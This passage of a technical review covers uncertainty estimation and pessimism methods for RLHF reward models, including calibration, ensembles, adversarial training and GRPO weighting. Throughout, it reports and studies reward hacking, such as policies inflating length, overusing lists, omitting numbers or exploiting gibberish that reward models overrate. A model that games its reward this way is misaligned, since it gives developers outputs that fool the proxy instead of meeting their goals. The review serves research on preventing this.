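Averaging quantiles can hide disagreement between attributes. Suppose an answer's predicted scores are 0 for safety and 1 for helpfulness, both with no uncertainty, and the two attributes are weighted equally. Every averaged quantile is then 0.5, so the final distribution has no spread.

Dorka states that the model captures aleatoric uncertainty. With the data Dorka used, the spread mostly measures how much ratings vary among answers with similar features, and some of that variation comes from differences the features miss. The spread doesn't directly measure disagreement between people, and Dorka leaves training on several conflicting ratings of the same answer for future work.

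The final reward model scored 91.2 on RewardBench, compared with 90.8 for a similar model that predicts single values. Dorka also trained two policies, one on the mean of the predicted distribution and one on a formula that penalises low quantiles. The second, risk-averse policy ended with higher low quantiles and a similar mean. But the same quantile model was used to train and evaluate both policies, so the experiment can't show whether either one overoptimised. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) also predicts quantiles and holds out part of the data to calibrate its uncertainty estimates.

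### Calibration

A reward model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match what people choose. Among all the pairs where it predicts a 70% preference for the first output, people should prefer that output 70% of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. An evaluator sorts $n$ predictions into bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$ by predicted probability and calculates

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{observed frequency in }B_m - \text{average prediction in }B_m\big|.$$

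Suppose 600 predictions average 70% confidence and come true 65% of the time, while 400 average 90% confidence and come true 80% of the time. The expected calibration error (ECE) is $0.6\times0.05+0.4\times0.10=0.07$.

A useless model can have a low ECE. Evaluators usually count each pair in both orders, so the first output wins exactly half the time, and a model that always predicts 50% has an ECE of zero. ECE also doesn't test $u$, since it uses only the predicted probabilities. *RewardUQ* therefore adds an error for the interval's bounds, which is positive when people's choices fall outside them on average. An interval from 0% to 100% always passes that test, so evaluators also need to check how often the model is both confident and right.

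Calibration matters more for some uses than for others. To decide which outputs need a human check, a developer only needs $u$ to rank them correctly. Subtracting a multiple of $u^2$ from the reward also requires $u$ to be the right size, because doubling $u$ quadruples the penalty. Hahami and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the labels. A dataset with one hard label per pair records an answer preferred by 51% of people in the same way as one preferred by 99%. They recommend training on the proportion of people who prefer each answer, or on an AI judge's stated confidence.

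### How the estimators compare

*RewardUQ*, released in February 2026, compares small heads, LoRA adapters, dropout on a DPO policy and the Bayesian linear head. It trains them on three preference datasets: UltraFeedback (about 62,000 comparisons), a set from the company Skywork (77,000) and the Tulu 3 preference data (273,000). It tests them on RewardBench.

The starting models were general-purpose Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork-Reward-V2 models with 0.6 to 8 billion. The Skywork-Reward-V2 models are Qwen3 models that Skywork had already tuned for reward prediction on about 26 million pairs. Because of the cost, the team ran LoRA and dropout only on models with up to 4 billion parameters.

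To rank the estimators, the team counted a prediction as confident if the intervals for the two outputs didn't overlap. If $a$ is the overall accuracy, $t$ the share of pairs on which the model is confident and right, and $f$ the share on which it is confident and wrong, then the score is

$$\frac{t}{a+0.2(1-a)}-\frac{f}{(1-a)+0.2a}.$$

A model with 80% accuracy that is confidently right on 50% of pairs and confidently wrong on 5% scores about 0.46.

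The Bayesian linear head performed best in most settings, but the small heads beat it on UltraFeedback. The choice of starting model mattered most. The Bayesian and small heads both rely on frozen features, and they did much better with models already tuned for reward prediction. On general-purpose models, they did worse than LoRA and dropout, which can adapt the features. Increasing model size brought diminishing returns, which the team attributes to overconfidence.

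The team concludes that most earlier studies would have benefited from starting with a tuned reward model. The advice is sensible, but it isn't clear how much the tuned models improved the uncertainty estimates themselves, because these models had already learned from 26 million preference pairs and the ranking score rises with accuracy.

The methods differed less in calibration. ECE was typically below 0.10 and the error of the bounds below 0.04, although the bound error rose sharply for small heads on the 32-billion-parameter model. The smallest models made many predictions close to 50%, where good calibration is easy. The team used different interval widths, with $c=2$ for small heads and dropout and $c=0.5$ for the Bayesian head, so values of $u$ aren't directly comparable across methods.

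The team didn't use any of the estimators to fine-tune a policy, because they wanted to keep the quality of the estimates separate from the complications of PPO and DPO. The ranking therefore doesn't show which estimator would best prevent overoptimisation.

### Does uncertainty rise on outputs the optimiser has found?

A reward model that is well calibrated on a fixed test set may not be well calibrated on the different outputs that fine-tuning produces. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) notes that good predictions on the original data don't guarantee good predictions on the optimised policy's outputs. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, one reward model's accuracy was 76% on other models' answers but 59% on the policy's own. If its average confidence stayed at 76%, its ECE on pairs of the policy's answers would be at least 0.17, even if it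 had been perfectly calibrated on the other models' answers.

Selection can favour overrated outputs even if the policy never changes. Suppose a reward model overrates 1% of outputs by enough to put them at the top. These errors barely affect a calibration test, because it averages over all outputs. But the best of 300 samples, a selection with a KL divergence of 4.7 nats from the policy, will be one of these outputs about 95% of the time. A useful $u$ has to be large on that 1%, however accurate it is elsewhere.

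Some evidence suggests that a reward model's uncertainty can be estimated. Zhang and colleagues tested their last-layer uncertainty estimate with a known gold reward, and report that it tracked the gap between the proxy and gold rewards and signalled overoptimisation.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, found that the answer depends on the features. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses its features during training to discard information that doesn't help predict preferences. They then measured how far each response lay from those of the policy before reinforcement learning, using the Mahalanobis distance

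$$D(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)},$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the earlier policy's features. Like the Bayesian head's $u$, this distance is large in directions where the reference data vary little. Across four language models and 15 datasets, hacked responses stood out as outliers, and the share of outliers rose sharply as training went on. Ordinary Euclidean distance and cosine distance did not separate them.

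In the features of a standard reward model, however, outliers did not reliably indicate hacking, so adding a distance measure to an existing reward model may not be enough. GPT-4 labelled responses as hacked or not using a list of common patterns. The result therefore covers familiar kinds of hacking better than new ones.

Distance from the training data and disagreement within an ensemble can also give opposite estimates of uncertainty. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a policy with DPO at three strengths of the KL constraint, then optimised each version against three reward models. As the constraint got stronger, the policy's responses lay closer to the reward models' training data, but the average disagreement rose from 1.80 to 2.03 to 2.09.

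This is weak evidence, because three values fall into a predicted order by chance one time in six. The reward models' loss also has no centring term, so some of the disagreement may come from arbitrary offsets. The paper links the effect to a loss of variety in the policy's word choices, but its measurements show almost no difference between the three versions.

The clearest gains come from a different estimate, the error of a small network trained to reproduce a reward model's internal features. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) trained this network on a language model's ordinary answers, so its error should be larger on unfamiliar ones. The method uses the squared error as $u$ and subtracts a multiple of it from the reward. Yu, Wu and Block trained the network only on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, and tested it there and on two harder benchmarks. The table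 gives the percentage of correct answers when choosing the best of 512 samples.

| Benchmark | Reward alone | Low $u$ alone | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5 | 80.3 | 81.1 |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 8.5 | 11.9 | 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 1.7 | 22.1 | 11.0 |

With the reward alone, accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.3% and then fell as the number of samples grew, so the penalty prevented nearly all of the decline. On the two harder benchmarks, ignoring the reward altogether worked best.

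The results depended heavily on the estimator's design. When the small predictor network was trained to reproduce the features of a random network instead of the reward model's, accuracy on GSM8K never exceeded 74.9% at 512 samples. A more powerful predictor also did slightly worse, apparently because it could reproduce unfamiliar features too.

This $u$ measures how far an answer departs from the language model's usual answers, which is not quite the same as error in the reward. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. Yu and colleagues think the answer probably looked unfamiliar because it also ignored the required format. A correct but unusual answer could be penalised in the same way.

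## Does penalising disagreement between reward models work?

An ensemble of reward models gives each output several scores, but fine-tuning needs one. Developers can average the scores, and can also lower the average where the models disagree. The rationale for this penalty is that the policy exploits errors that only some of the models make. Averaging already dilutes such errors, so a fair test compares the penalised average with both a plain average and a single reward model.

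### Three ways to combine the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for combining the scores $r_1,\dots,r_K$ of $K$ reward models:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \bar r, \qquad R_{\text{min}} = \min_k r_k, \qquad R_{\text{var}} = \bar r - \lambda s^2.$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average score, $s^2$ is the variance of the scores and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose five reward models score two answers to the same prompt.

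| Answer | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.005 |
| B | 3.5, 3.4, 3.6, 3.5, −1.0 | 2.6 | −1.0 | 4.055 |

The mean prefers B and the minimum prefers A. The variance penalty prefers B while $\lambda$ is small and switches to A at about 0.15. (The table divides by $K-1$ to get the variance. Coste and colleagues divide by $K$, which would move the switch to about 0.19.)

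None of these rules distinguishes a dissenting member that is right from one that is wrong. If the dissenting member detected an invented citation that the other four missed, A is the better choice. If it gave a low score only because the format was unfamiliar, taking the minimum rejects a good answer because of one model's error. The penalty from taking the minimum also grows with the size of the ensemble. With normally distributed scores, the minimum is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean for five members and 1.87 for 20.

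The mean also has a practical advantage over the minimum and the variance, because it works even if the reward models' scores have no common zero point.

### Pessimism as a game against an adversary

Hahami and colleagues derived all three rules from one formula. Let $p$ be the distribution of the reward that an output might deserve. For an ensemble, $p$ gives each member's score a probability of $1/K$. An adversary may replace $p$ with any other distribution $Q$ to make the expected reward as low as possible, but pays $\beta$ for each nat of KL divergence from $p$. The effective reward is what remains after the adversary's best move:

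$$\tilde r = \min_Q \big\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p) \big\}.$$

To solve this, define $Q^*(r) = p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}/C$ with $C = \mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]$. Writing out the KL divergence between $Q$ and $Q^*$ and rearranging gives, for every $Q$,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p) = \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,Q^*) - \beta \log C.$$

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The adversary therefore chooses $Q^*$, and

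$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

If $\beta$ is very large, the adversary can't afford to change anything and $\tilde r$ is the mean. As $\beta$ approaches zero, changes become free, the adversary puts all the weight on the lowest score, and $\tilde r$ becomes the minimum. In between, expanding the formula in powers of $1/\beta$ gives

$$\tilde r = \bar r - \frac{s^2}{2\beta} + \frac{\kappa_3}{6\beta^2} - \cdots,$$

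where $\kappa_3$ measures how lopsided the distribution is. For a normal distribution, every term after the second is zero. The variance penalty is therefore exact for normally distributed rewards, with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$, and a truncation of the series for others.

The truncation can produce badly wrong scores. At $\beta = 0.25$, which makes $\lambda = 2$, both formulas give answer A about 1.99. The exact formula gives B about −0.6, but the truncated one gives it about −5.5, far below the lowest score from any member. The next term in the series would subtract another 23 points. At a $\beta$ of about 3.4, the two formulas nearly agree, and both switch from scoring B higher to scoring A higher.

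Hahami and colleagues still recommend the truncated version for ensembles of three to ten members, because the later terms are hard to estimate from so few scores. A developer who follows this advice could at least stop the result from falling below the lowest score.

Hahami and colleagues also set the adversary's $\beta$ equal to the coefficient of the KL penalty in fine-tuning, so $\lambda$ doesn't need tuning. They note that the two could differ. This default is much more pessimistic than it looks. For an ensemble, the exact formula lies between the lowest score and that score plus $\beta\log K$. With five members and a KL coefficient of 0.1, it is within about 0.16 points of the lowest score. The truncated formula also becomes extreme. Coste and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.1$ in some PPO runs with a KL coefficient of 0.01, for which the default would be 50. Hahami and colleagues suggest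 that a tuned $\lambda$ may be compensating for badly calibrated variances. Their paper is theoretical, so the default still has no experimental support.

Almost the same derivation can justify optimism. If a developer follows a Bayesian argument in the same paper and averages the exponential weights $e^{r/\beta}$ over the uncertain reward, the effective reward is $+\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/\beta}]$. This is never below the mean, and it gives B a value of about 3.45 at $\beta = 0.25$. Uncertainty about a reward is therefore not in itself a reason to lower it. The case for pessimism depends on the policy finding mostly overrated outputs, and on the ensemble members disagreeing more about those outputs than about others.

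### The first tests, with a gold reward

Coste and colleagues tested the three rules using Gao and colleagues' design. A reward model with 7 billion parameters, trained on human preferences, served as the gold reward and labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. The team then trained reward models with 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters on those labels. Each ensemble had five members trained on the same data. They differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights of the last layer and the order of the examples. In half of the conditions, the team flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators.

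Best-of-n sampling used up to 12,500 answers per prompt, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats. With 44-million-parameter reward models and clean labels, all three rules raised the final gold score by about 30% over the average single reward model. With noisy labels, the gain was up to about 75%. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimisation in either case, but the mean did with noisy labels.

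Overoptimisation was harder to control with PPO. Without a KL penalty, taking the ensemble's minimum reward or penalising its variance reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, prevented it while barely lowering the gold score. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the final score. Ensembles of four or five reward models worked about equally well, and better than ensembles of three.

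This experiment is now dated, and its main results come from reward models with 44 million parameters. It flipped labels at random, whereas people disagree more about some kinds of answer than others. Its gold reward was correct by definition, so the experiment leaves out any mistakes that every ensemble member would learn from real annotators.

### Different seeds, similar mistakes

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, ran a larger study at Google on real human preferences and reached a less favourable conclusion. They asked whether ensemble members that share a pretrained model differ enough to reveal each other's errors. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models per task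 and size.

The 25 models performed almost identically on held-out comparisons but differed under optimisation. The largest ones averaged 71.4% accuracy on summaries of Reddit posts, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of these models each picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose the same one 57% of the time if they shared a pretraining seed and 40% of the time if they didn't. The outputs a model scored highest also received lower scores from models with other pretraining seeds than from models with the same seed. Models that share a seed therefore tend to overrate the same outputs, which a model with a different seed would score lower.

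The team compared ensembles of five reward models that differed only in fine-tuning seed with ensembles of five that also differed in pretraining seed. The reward models had 3 billion parameters and were used to select one of 64 summaries or one of 32 assistant replies. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the selected output beat the starting policy's, according to a larger T5 reward model.

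| Rule | Summaries, same pretraining | Summaries, different pretraining | Replies, same pretraining | Replies, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3 | – | 77.9 | – |
| Mean | 87.3 | 90.0 | 80.5 | 81.6 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2 | 89.5 | 78.8 | 79.7 |
| Median | 86.7 | 88.9 | 79.0 | 79.8 |
| Minimum | 86.8 | 88.3 | 78.8 | 79.2 |

The plain mean ranked first in every column. For summaries, changing the pretraining seed helped more than any choice of rule for combining the reward models. Averaging produced all of the improvement over a single reward model, and penalising disagreement slightly reduced it.

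The cautious rules did slightly better than the mean in one setting. Subtracting the standard deviation won 73.1% of the time, compared with 72.1% for the mean, when summaries were chosen by ensembles of the smallest reward models with different pretraining seeds. This may explain part of the difference from the results of Coste and colleagues, who used even smaller main reward models and noisier labels. When each member is unreliable, one extreme score can distort the average of five, and the penalty limits that distortion.

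Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from its starting point than best-of-n did, and ensembles did not always stop the evaluator's score from falling. In the assistant task with the smallest reward models, the average score for a single reward model fell from 1.03 to −0.35 when Eisenstein and colleagues lowered the KL coefficient from 0.05 to 0.025. Under the same change, the score fell from 1.75 to 1.22 when they used the mean of reward models with different pretraining seeds, and from 1.70 to 0.64 when they subtracted the standard deviation from that mean. Both ensembles therefore declined less than the single model, but the one with the penalty declined more than the one without it. With the largest reward models, the score did not fall under either rule, and the two ended with almost equal scores.

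These figures may overstate the ensembles' performance, because the evaluator was trained on the same kind of comparisons as the members. The team also used a prompted language model, PaLM 2, as a judge. Ensembles still beat single reward models in its ratings, but the ratings showed more reward hacking after reinforcement learning.

### Errors that every member makes

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for reward hacks that survived in policies trained on the average of five members with different pretraining seeds. They found several:

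- In the assistant task, about half of the replies became lists. Only about 8% of the replies in the preference data were lists, and these were no more common among the preferred replies than among the rejected ones.
- Summaries doubled in length and copied passages from the source that were twice as long.
- When the reward measured factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

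In each case the individual members rewarded the same change, probably because they extrapolate in the same way. Suppose three members have learned to add 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 points for each extra sentence, because somewhat longer answers were better in the data. The minimum still rises by 0.9 points per extra sentence, however long the answer gets. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the variance-penalised score rises until the answer is 100 sentences too long.

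Averaging the scores of an ensemble of reward models reduces the errors specific to each member, but not the error they all share. Suppose each member's error is the sum of a shared part and an independent individual part, each with a variance of 1. The typical error is then 1.41 points for one reward model, 1.10 for the average of five, and 1 for the average of infinitely many. The variance among the members' scores is about 1 however large the shared error is, so penalising that variance doesn't reduce the shared error. Using different pretraining seeds helps because it turns some of the shared error into individual error, which averaging can reduce. Averaging the members' weights into one reward model takes less compute, but leaves no disagreement to measure.

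*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for the mean rule. As the number $n$ of independently trained reward models grows, the gold reward of the optimal policy approaches that of a policy trained on the average of all the reward models the procedure could produce. The gap shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt n$. Hacking disappears in the limit if that average equals the gold reward, but if the average contains a shared bias, the policy still exploits it.

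A developer can't use the theorem to choose how many ensemble members to train, because its bound includes a constant that can be as large as $e^{2M/\beta}/\beta$, where $M$ is the largest absolute reward and $\beta$ is the KL coefficient. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a coefficient of 0.1, the constant can reach almost 5 billion. The paper includes no experiments on ensembles, so its contribution here is to explain the pattern that Eisenstein and colleagues had observed.

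### Do the members disagree about hacked outputs?

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, tested whether disagreement between reward models predicts answer quality. They relabelled a preference dataset with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and trained two 8-billion-parameter proxies on it that differed only in random seed. On ordinary answers from the starting policy, the proxies' disagreement was almost uncorrelated with the gold score (−0.05).

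They then trained a second policy to search for answers that one proxy scored high and the other very low. Among those answers, the correlation was −0.70. Strong disagreement was therefore a good indicator that an answer was bad, but mild disagreement indicated little.

The search accounts for some of this pattern, because it looked for answers that one proxy scored low. The correlation shows that such a low score is usually right, but it doesn't show how often ordinary fine-tuning leads to such answers. Another result suggests that this is rare. The team counted an answer as a clear failure if its proxy score was above average and its gold score was about two standard deviations below. The search produced clear failures on more than 90% of prompts, while ordinary fine-tuning that ran for three times the best number of steps produced them on 1% to 3%. Many of the other overtrained answers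 were still good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting.

Measurements taken during fine-tuning give some support to the idea that disagreement between reward models reveals reward hacking. In the PPO runs of Coste and colleagues with clean labels, the variance among the ensemble's rewards almost tripled when the policy optimised their mean. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that reward models agreed less about how to rank summaries as training continued, especially when the KL penalty was weak, because the policy had moved towards outputs that suited particular reward models. Disagreement increases much less when the policy produces more lists, longer summaries or summaries that omit numbers.

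With noisy labels, the variance between the reward models rose about 2.5-fold when the policy was trained on their mean reward, but only by about 20% when training also penalised the variance. The smaller rise is weak evidence of safety, because the second policy was trained to keep the variance low and could have done so by finding errors that all the models share. Testing it with a held-out reward model, preferably one with different pretraining, would help to rule that out.

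### When good new outputs cause disagreement

Fine-tuning is supposed to produce answers better than those in the training data, and reward models may disagree about these better answers too. Suppose the earlier example had a third answer C, an unusual but correct proof, with scores of 4.5, 4.0, 3.5, 2.0 and 1.0, which have a mean of 3.0 and a variance of 2.125. Taking the minimum score ranks C below the safe answer A, and so does the variance penalty once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.47. With $\lambda$ between 0.15 and 0.47, the penalty rejects the bad answer B and keeps C, but a developer can't find that range without already knowing which answers are good.

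The KL-penalised objective magnifies the effect of penalising disagreement. At its optimum, a penalty of $\lambda s^2$ divides an output's odds, relative to an output with the same mean reward and no disagreement, by $e^{\lambda s^2/\beta}$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a variance of $s^2 = 1$ and a KL coefficient of $\beta = 0.01$, that factor is about 22,000, so a policy trained to the optimum would almost never produce the disputed output.

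If disagreement is unrelated to quality among ordinary answers, as Bukharin and colleagues found, subtracting it adds noise to the reward. If the penalty is unrelated to the mean score and has half its standard deviation, the correlation between reward and quality falls by about 11%, and so does the initial gain from optimisation. A penalty that applies only above a high threshold would avoid most of this loss and still catch strong disagreement. It would also still reject C if the threshold were below 2.

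When reward models disagree about whether an output is good, new comparisons from annotators can settle the question, which a rule for combining the models' scores can't do. Disagreement may therefore be more useful for choosing which outputs to show annotators than for setting the reward.

### Moving the variance into the constraint

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, leave the reward unchanged and use the variance to scale the KL term. Their objective for an output is

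$$r(x,y) - \beta\, s^2(x,y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Raising the probability of an output costs more when the members disagree about it. The paper gives the optimal policy as proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta s^2)$, but that formula can't be quite right, because adding the same constant to every reward would change the policy. Solving the problem with the condition that probabilities sum to one gives

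$$\pi(y\mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)-m(x)}{\beta s^2(x,y)} - 1\right),$$

where $m(x)$ is whatever number makes the sum correct. An output with an enormous variance ends up with about 37% of its original probability, whatever its score. This is much gentler than a variance penalty on the reward, which would drive its probability to zero.

The team fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on the average score from ten 2-billion-parameter reward models, and used a larger reward model as the true reward. They trained 80 policies with ordinary PPO and 80 with the new objective. The average true reward was 0.31 with ordinary PPO and 0.34 with the new objective, a difference that could easily be chance. But the variance across policies fell from 0.076 to 0.012, and the share that ended up worse than the starting policy fell from 29% to 5%.

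The method made results more reliable but no better on average. That is useful to a developer who can train only one policy. A developer who could train ten and identify the best one might prefer ordinary PPO. If the results are roughly normally distributed, the best of ten ordinary policies would score about 0.73 and the best of ten variance-aware policies about 0.51.

Six further experiments also found lower risk, though in one it fell only from 48% to 41%. A prompted language model gave a range of scores for each answer. The training reward was drawn at random from that range, and the midpoint of the range was treated as the true score. The reward errors therefore averaged zero, and the variance measured their size exactly. These experiments test resistance to noise, whereas reward hacking usually exploits systematic errors.

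### Teaching the reward model to be pessimistic

Bukharin and colleagues concluded from the correlation near zero that penalising disagreement during policy training was not ideal, so they used disagreement to improve the reward model instead. They kept the answers from their search that the target reward model rated highly and on which the reward models disagreed unusually strongly. They paired each one with an above-average answer from the starting policy and labelled the starting policy's answer as preferred. They then added about 1,000 of these pairs to the training data and retrained the reward model. After two rounds, the search stopped finding new failures.

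The search also worked on leading public reward models. One gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and a third to text without punctuation. Human judges confirmed that the flawed answer was worse in 79% to 100% of the pairs, depending on the reward model. Any remaining pairs would train a reward model on the wrong preference if a developer added them to the training data without checking.

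Policies trained on the improved reward models kept improving on the starting policy for two to three times as many steps as in ordinary RLHF. They matched or beat policies trained on the mean of an ensemble, with or without the standard deviation subtracted. Peak quality rose only slightly, so most of the benefit was protection against training for too long. The whole procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF. The search also can't find an answer that both reward models overrate, a limitation it shares with the ensemble.

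Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, do without an ensemble. They start from an ordinary reward model and a set of human comparisons. At each step the policy writes 64 answers to a prompt, and the reward model picks its favourite. An update then lowers the favourite's score relative to a reference answer, while a second term in the loss keeps the reward model's predictions close to the human choices. The objective is

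$$\min_r\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y_{\text{best}}) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big] + w\,L(r),$$

where $L$ is the usual loss on the comparisons and $w$ sets its weight. In effect, the method considers every reward function that explains the data reasonably well and chooses one that gives its own favourite answers little credit. It resembles a minimum over a huge ensemble, but with an important difference. The minimum can use a different member's objection for each output, while this method has to settle on one reward function for all of them. That makes it less pessimistic.

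The team then trained summarisation policies with PPO and had a language model compare the results with human summaries.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Wins against human summaries (%) | Divergence from reference model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2 | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2 | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0 | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8 | 114.0 |

Pessimistic training prevented the collapse that follows when a developer trains against an ordinary reward model without a KL penalty. The resulting policy performed practically the same as the standard recipe (40.8% and 40.2%). Using both safeguards gave a worse result than using either one, as expected if the combined pessimism rules out good outputs. The gain was clearer on film reviews, where the policy had to write positive text and the true reward was known. The method scored 98.3 on this task, compared with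 91.8 for PPO with a KL penalty and 95.0 for DPO. The policy and reward models for summarisation had only 1 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

### Limiting the value of an extreme score

A developer can also distrust very high scores without estimating any uncertainty. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) replaces the reward with the probability that people would prefer the output to a reference answer, averaged over $M$ references:

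$$r_{\text{RL}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma\big(r - r_{\text{ref}}^{m}\big).$$

This reward can't exceed 1. An output that scores two points above a reference answer gets 0.88, one four points above gets 0.98, and one eight points above gets 0.9997. Overtaking the reference therefore increases the policy's reward a lot, but raising the score much further adds little, which helps because the reward model is probably least reliable at high scores. The method can't distinguish outstanding answers from overrated ones with the same score, so it reduces the reward for both equally.

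The transformed reward always rises with the original one, so the transformation never changes which of two answers to the same prompt ranks higher. It therefore has no effect on best-of-n, but in reinforcement learning it changes how strongly training favours each output.

With an ensemble, however, the same transform can change the ranking. Suppose all five members in the earlier example give the reference answer a score of zero. Converting each member's score to a probability and then averaging gives A 0.88 and B 0.83, although B has the higher mean score. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so the four members that score B highly can add little to its average, while the fifth member's 0.27 pulls it down. This gives a mild penalty for disagreement with no $\lambda$ to tune, but an output that all five members overrate still scores close to 1.

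## What happens when trust weights are applied to the training update?

A reward penalty changes the score that fine-tuning aims for, while a trust weight changes how strongly the policy responds to the score. The difference shows most in long runs. Suppose a developer multiplies the reward term for one prompt by a weight $w$ and leaves the KL penalty alone. The optimal policy for that prompt becomes

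$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(w\,r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

which is what a KL coefficient of $\beta/w$ would give. Halving the weight is therefore the same as doubling the KL coefficient for that prompt, and the highest-scoring output stays the same. Without a KL penalty, a prompt's weight mainly determines how soon the policy reaches that output.

Weights on individual outputs can do more because they shrink each output's advantage towards zero. An uncertain output can then end up with a smaller advantage than a reliable one that scored lower. But as long as the weight is positive, the update still pushes up the probability of an overrated output that scored above the group's mean.

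### The weight already inside GRPO

GRPO weights each prompt by dividing its advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Four outputs with rewards of 0.249, 0.250, 0.250 and 0.251 get advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Four outputs with rewards of 0.15, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.85 get the same advantages, although their rewards span 0.7 points instead of 0.002. GRPO therefore scales reward differences 350 times as much in the first group as in the second. If the differences in the first group are noise, the policy still makes a full-sized update based on them.

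Image reward models are prone to this because they often give near-identical scores to similar pictures. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call the result an "illusory advantage" and show that the gradient contains a factor of $1/\sigma_r$, where $\sigma_r$ is the group's standard deviation. The reward differences in such a group shrink along with $\sigma_r$, so the update stays about the same size when it should become smaller.

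*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) writes each reward as a true value $f_i$ plus noise with variance $\tau^2$, so that

$$\sigma_r^2 \approx \mathrm{Var}(f) + \tau^2.$$

If the noise variance is nine times the variance of the true values, about 90% of the squared advantage is noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the error in a prompt's gradient that is inversely proportional to the variance of its rewards. Halving the spread of the rewards while the noise stays the same quadruples that bound, and a developer would need four times as many outputs per prompt to bring it back down. Dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma_r$ also weakens the KL penalty. Relative to the original rewards, the KL coefficient is effectively $\beta\sigma_r$, so the penalty constrains the policy least on the prompts where the scores carry the least information.

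The simplest fix is to subtract the mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says this version, called Dr. GRPO, prevents unstable gradients on very easy or very hard prompts, whose rewards vary little. Its advantages differ only by a constant factor from those of an older method that compares each output with the average of the others. With eight outputs the factor is 8/7, which a small change in the learning rate can offset.

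Several experiments support dropping the division. *GARDO* (2025), whose main method is a selective KL penalty, found that dropping it also reduced reward hacking in image generators. In text, *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* found that dropping it improved the quality and variety of answers when a Bradley–Terry reward model supplied the scores, but had little effect when rewards were sparse and noise-free. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) found that the division generally lowered final performance on arithmetic puzzles whose answers a program can check, so noise in a learned reward may not be the only reason to drop it.

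*Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) lists two alternatives: filtering out prompts whose rewards hardly vary and using reward models that discriminate better. Wang and colleagues object that smaller advantages only slow the policy's drift towards a flawed score. They replace the scores with win rates, where a vision-language model compares every pair of images in a group and each image's reward is the share of comparisons it wins.

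Training the image generator FLUX.1-dev on win rates raised its score for following prompts from 61.3 to 69.5, while ordinary training on UnifiedReward raised it to 63.6. The score from ImageReward, which was not used in training any version, rose from 1.27 to 1.38 with UnifiedReward and to 1.44 with win rates. However, the pairwise judge was a different model from UnifiedReward, so part of the gain may come from a better judge. Win rates also don't remove the illusory advantage. If the judge ranks eight images consistently, their win rates run from 0 to 1 in steps of one seventh, whether the best image is far better than the worst or barely distinguishable from it. The method then divides by the standard deviation as before.

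### UARM: weights from prediction intervals

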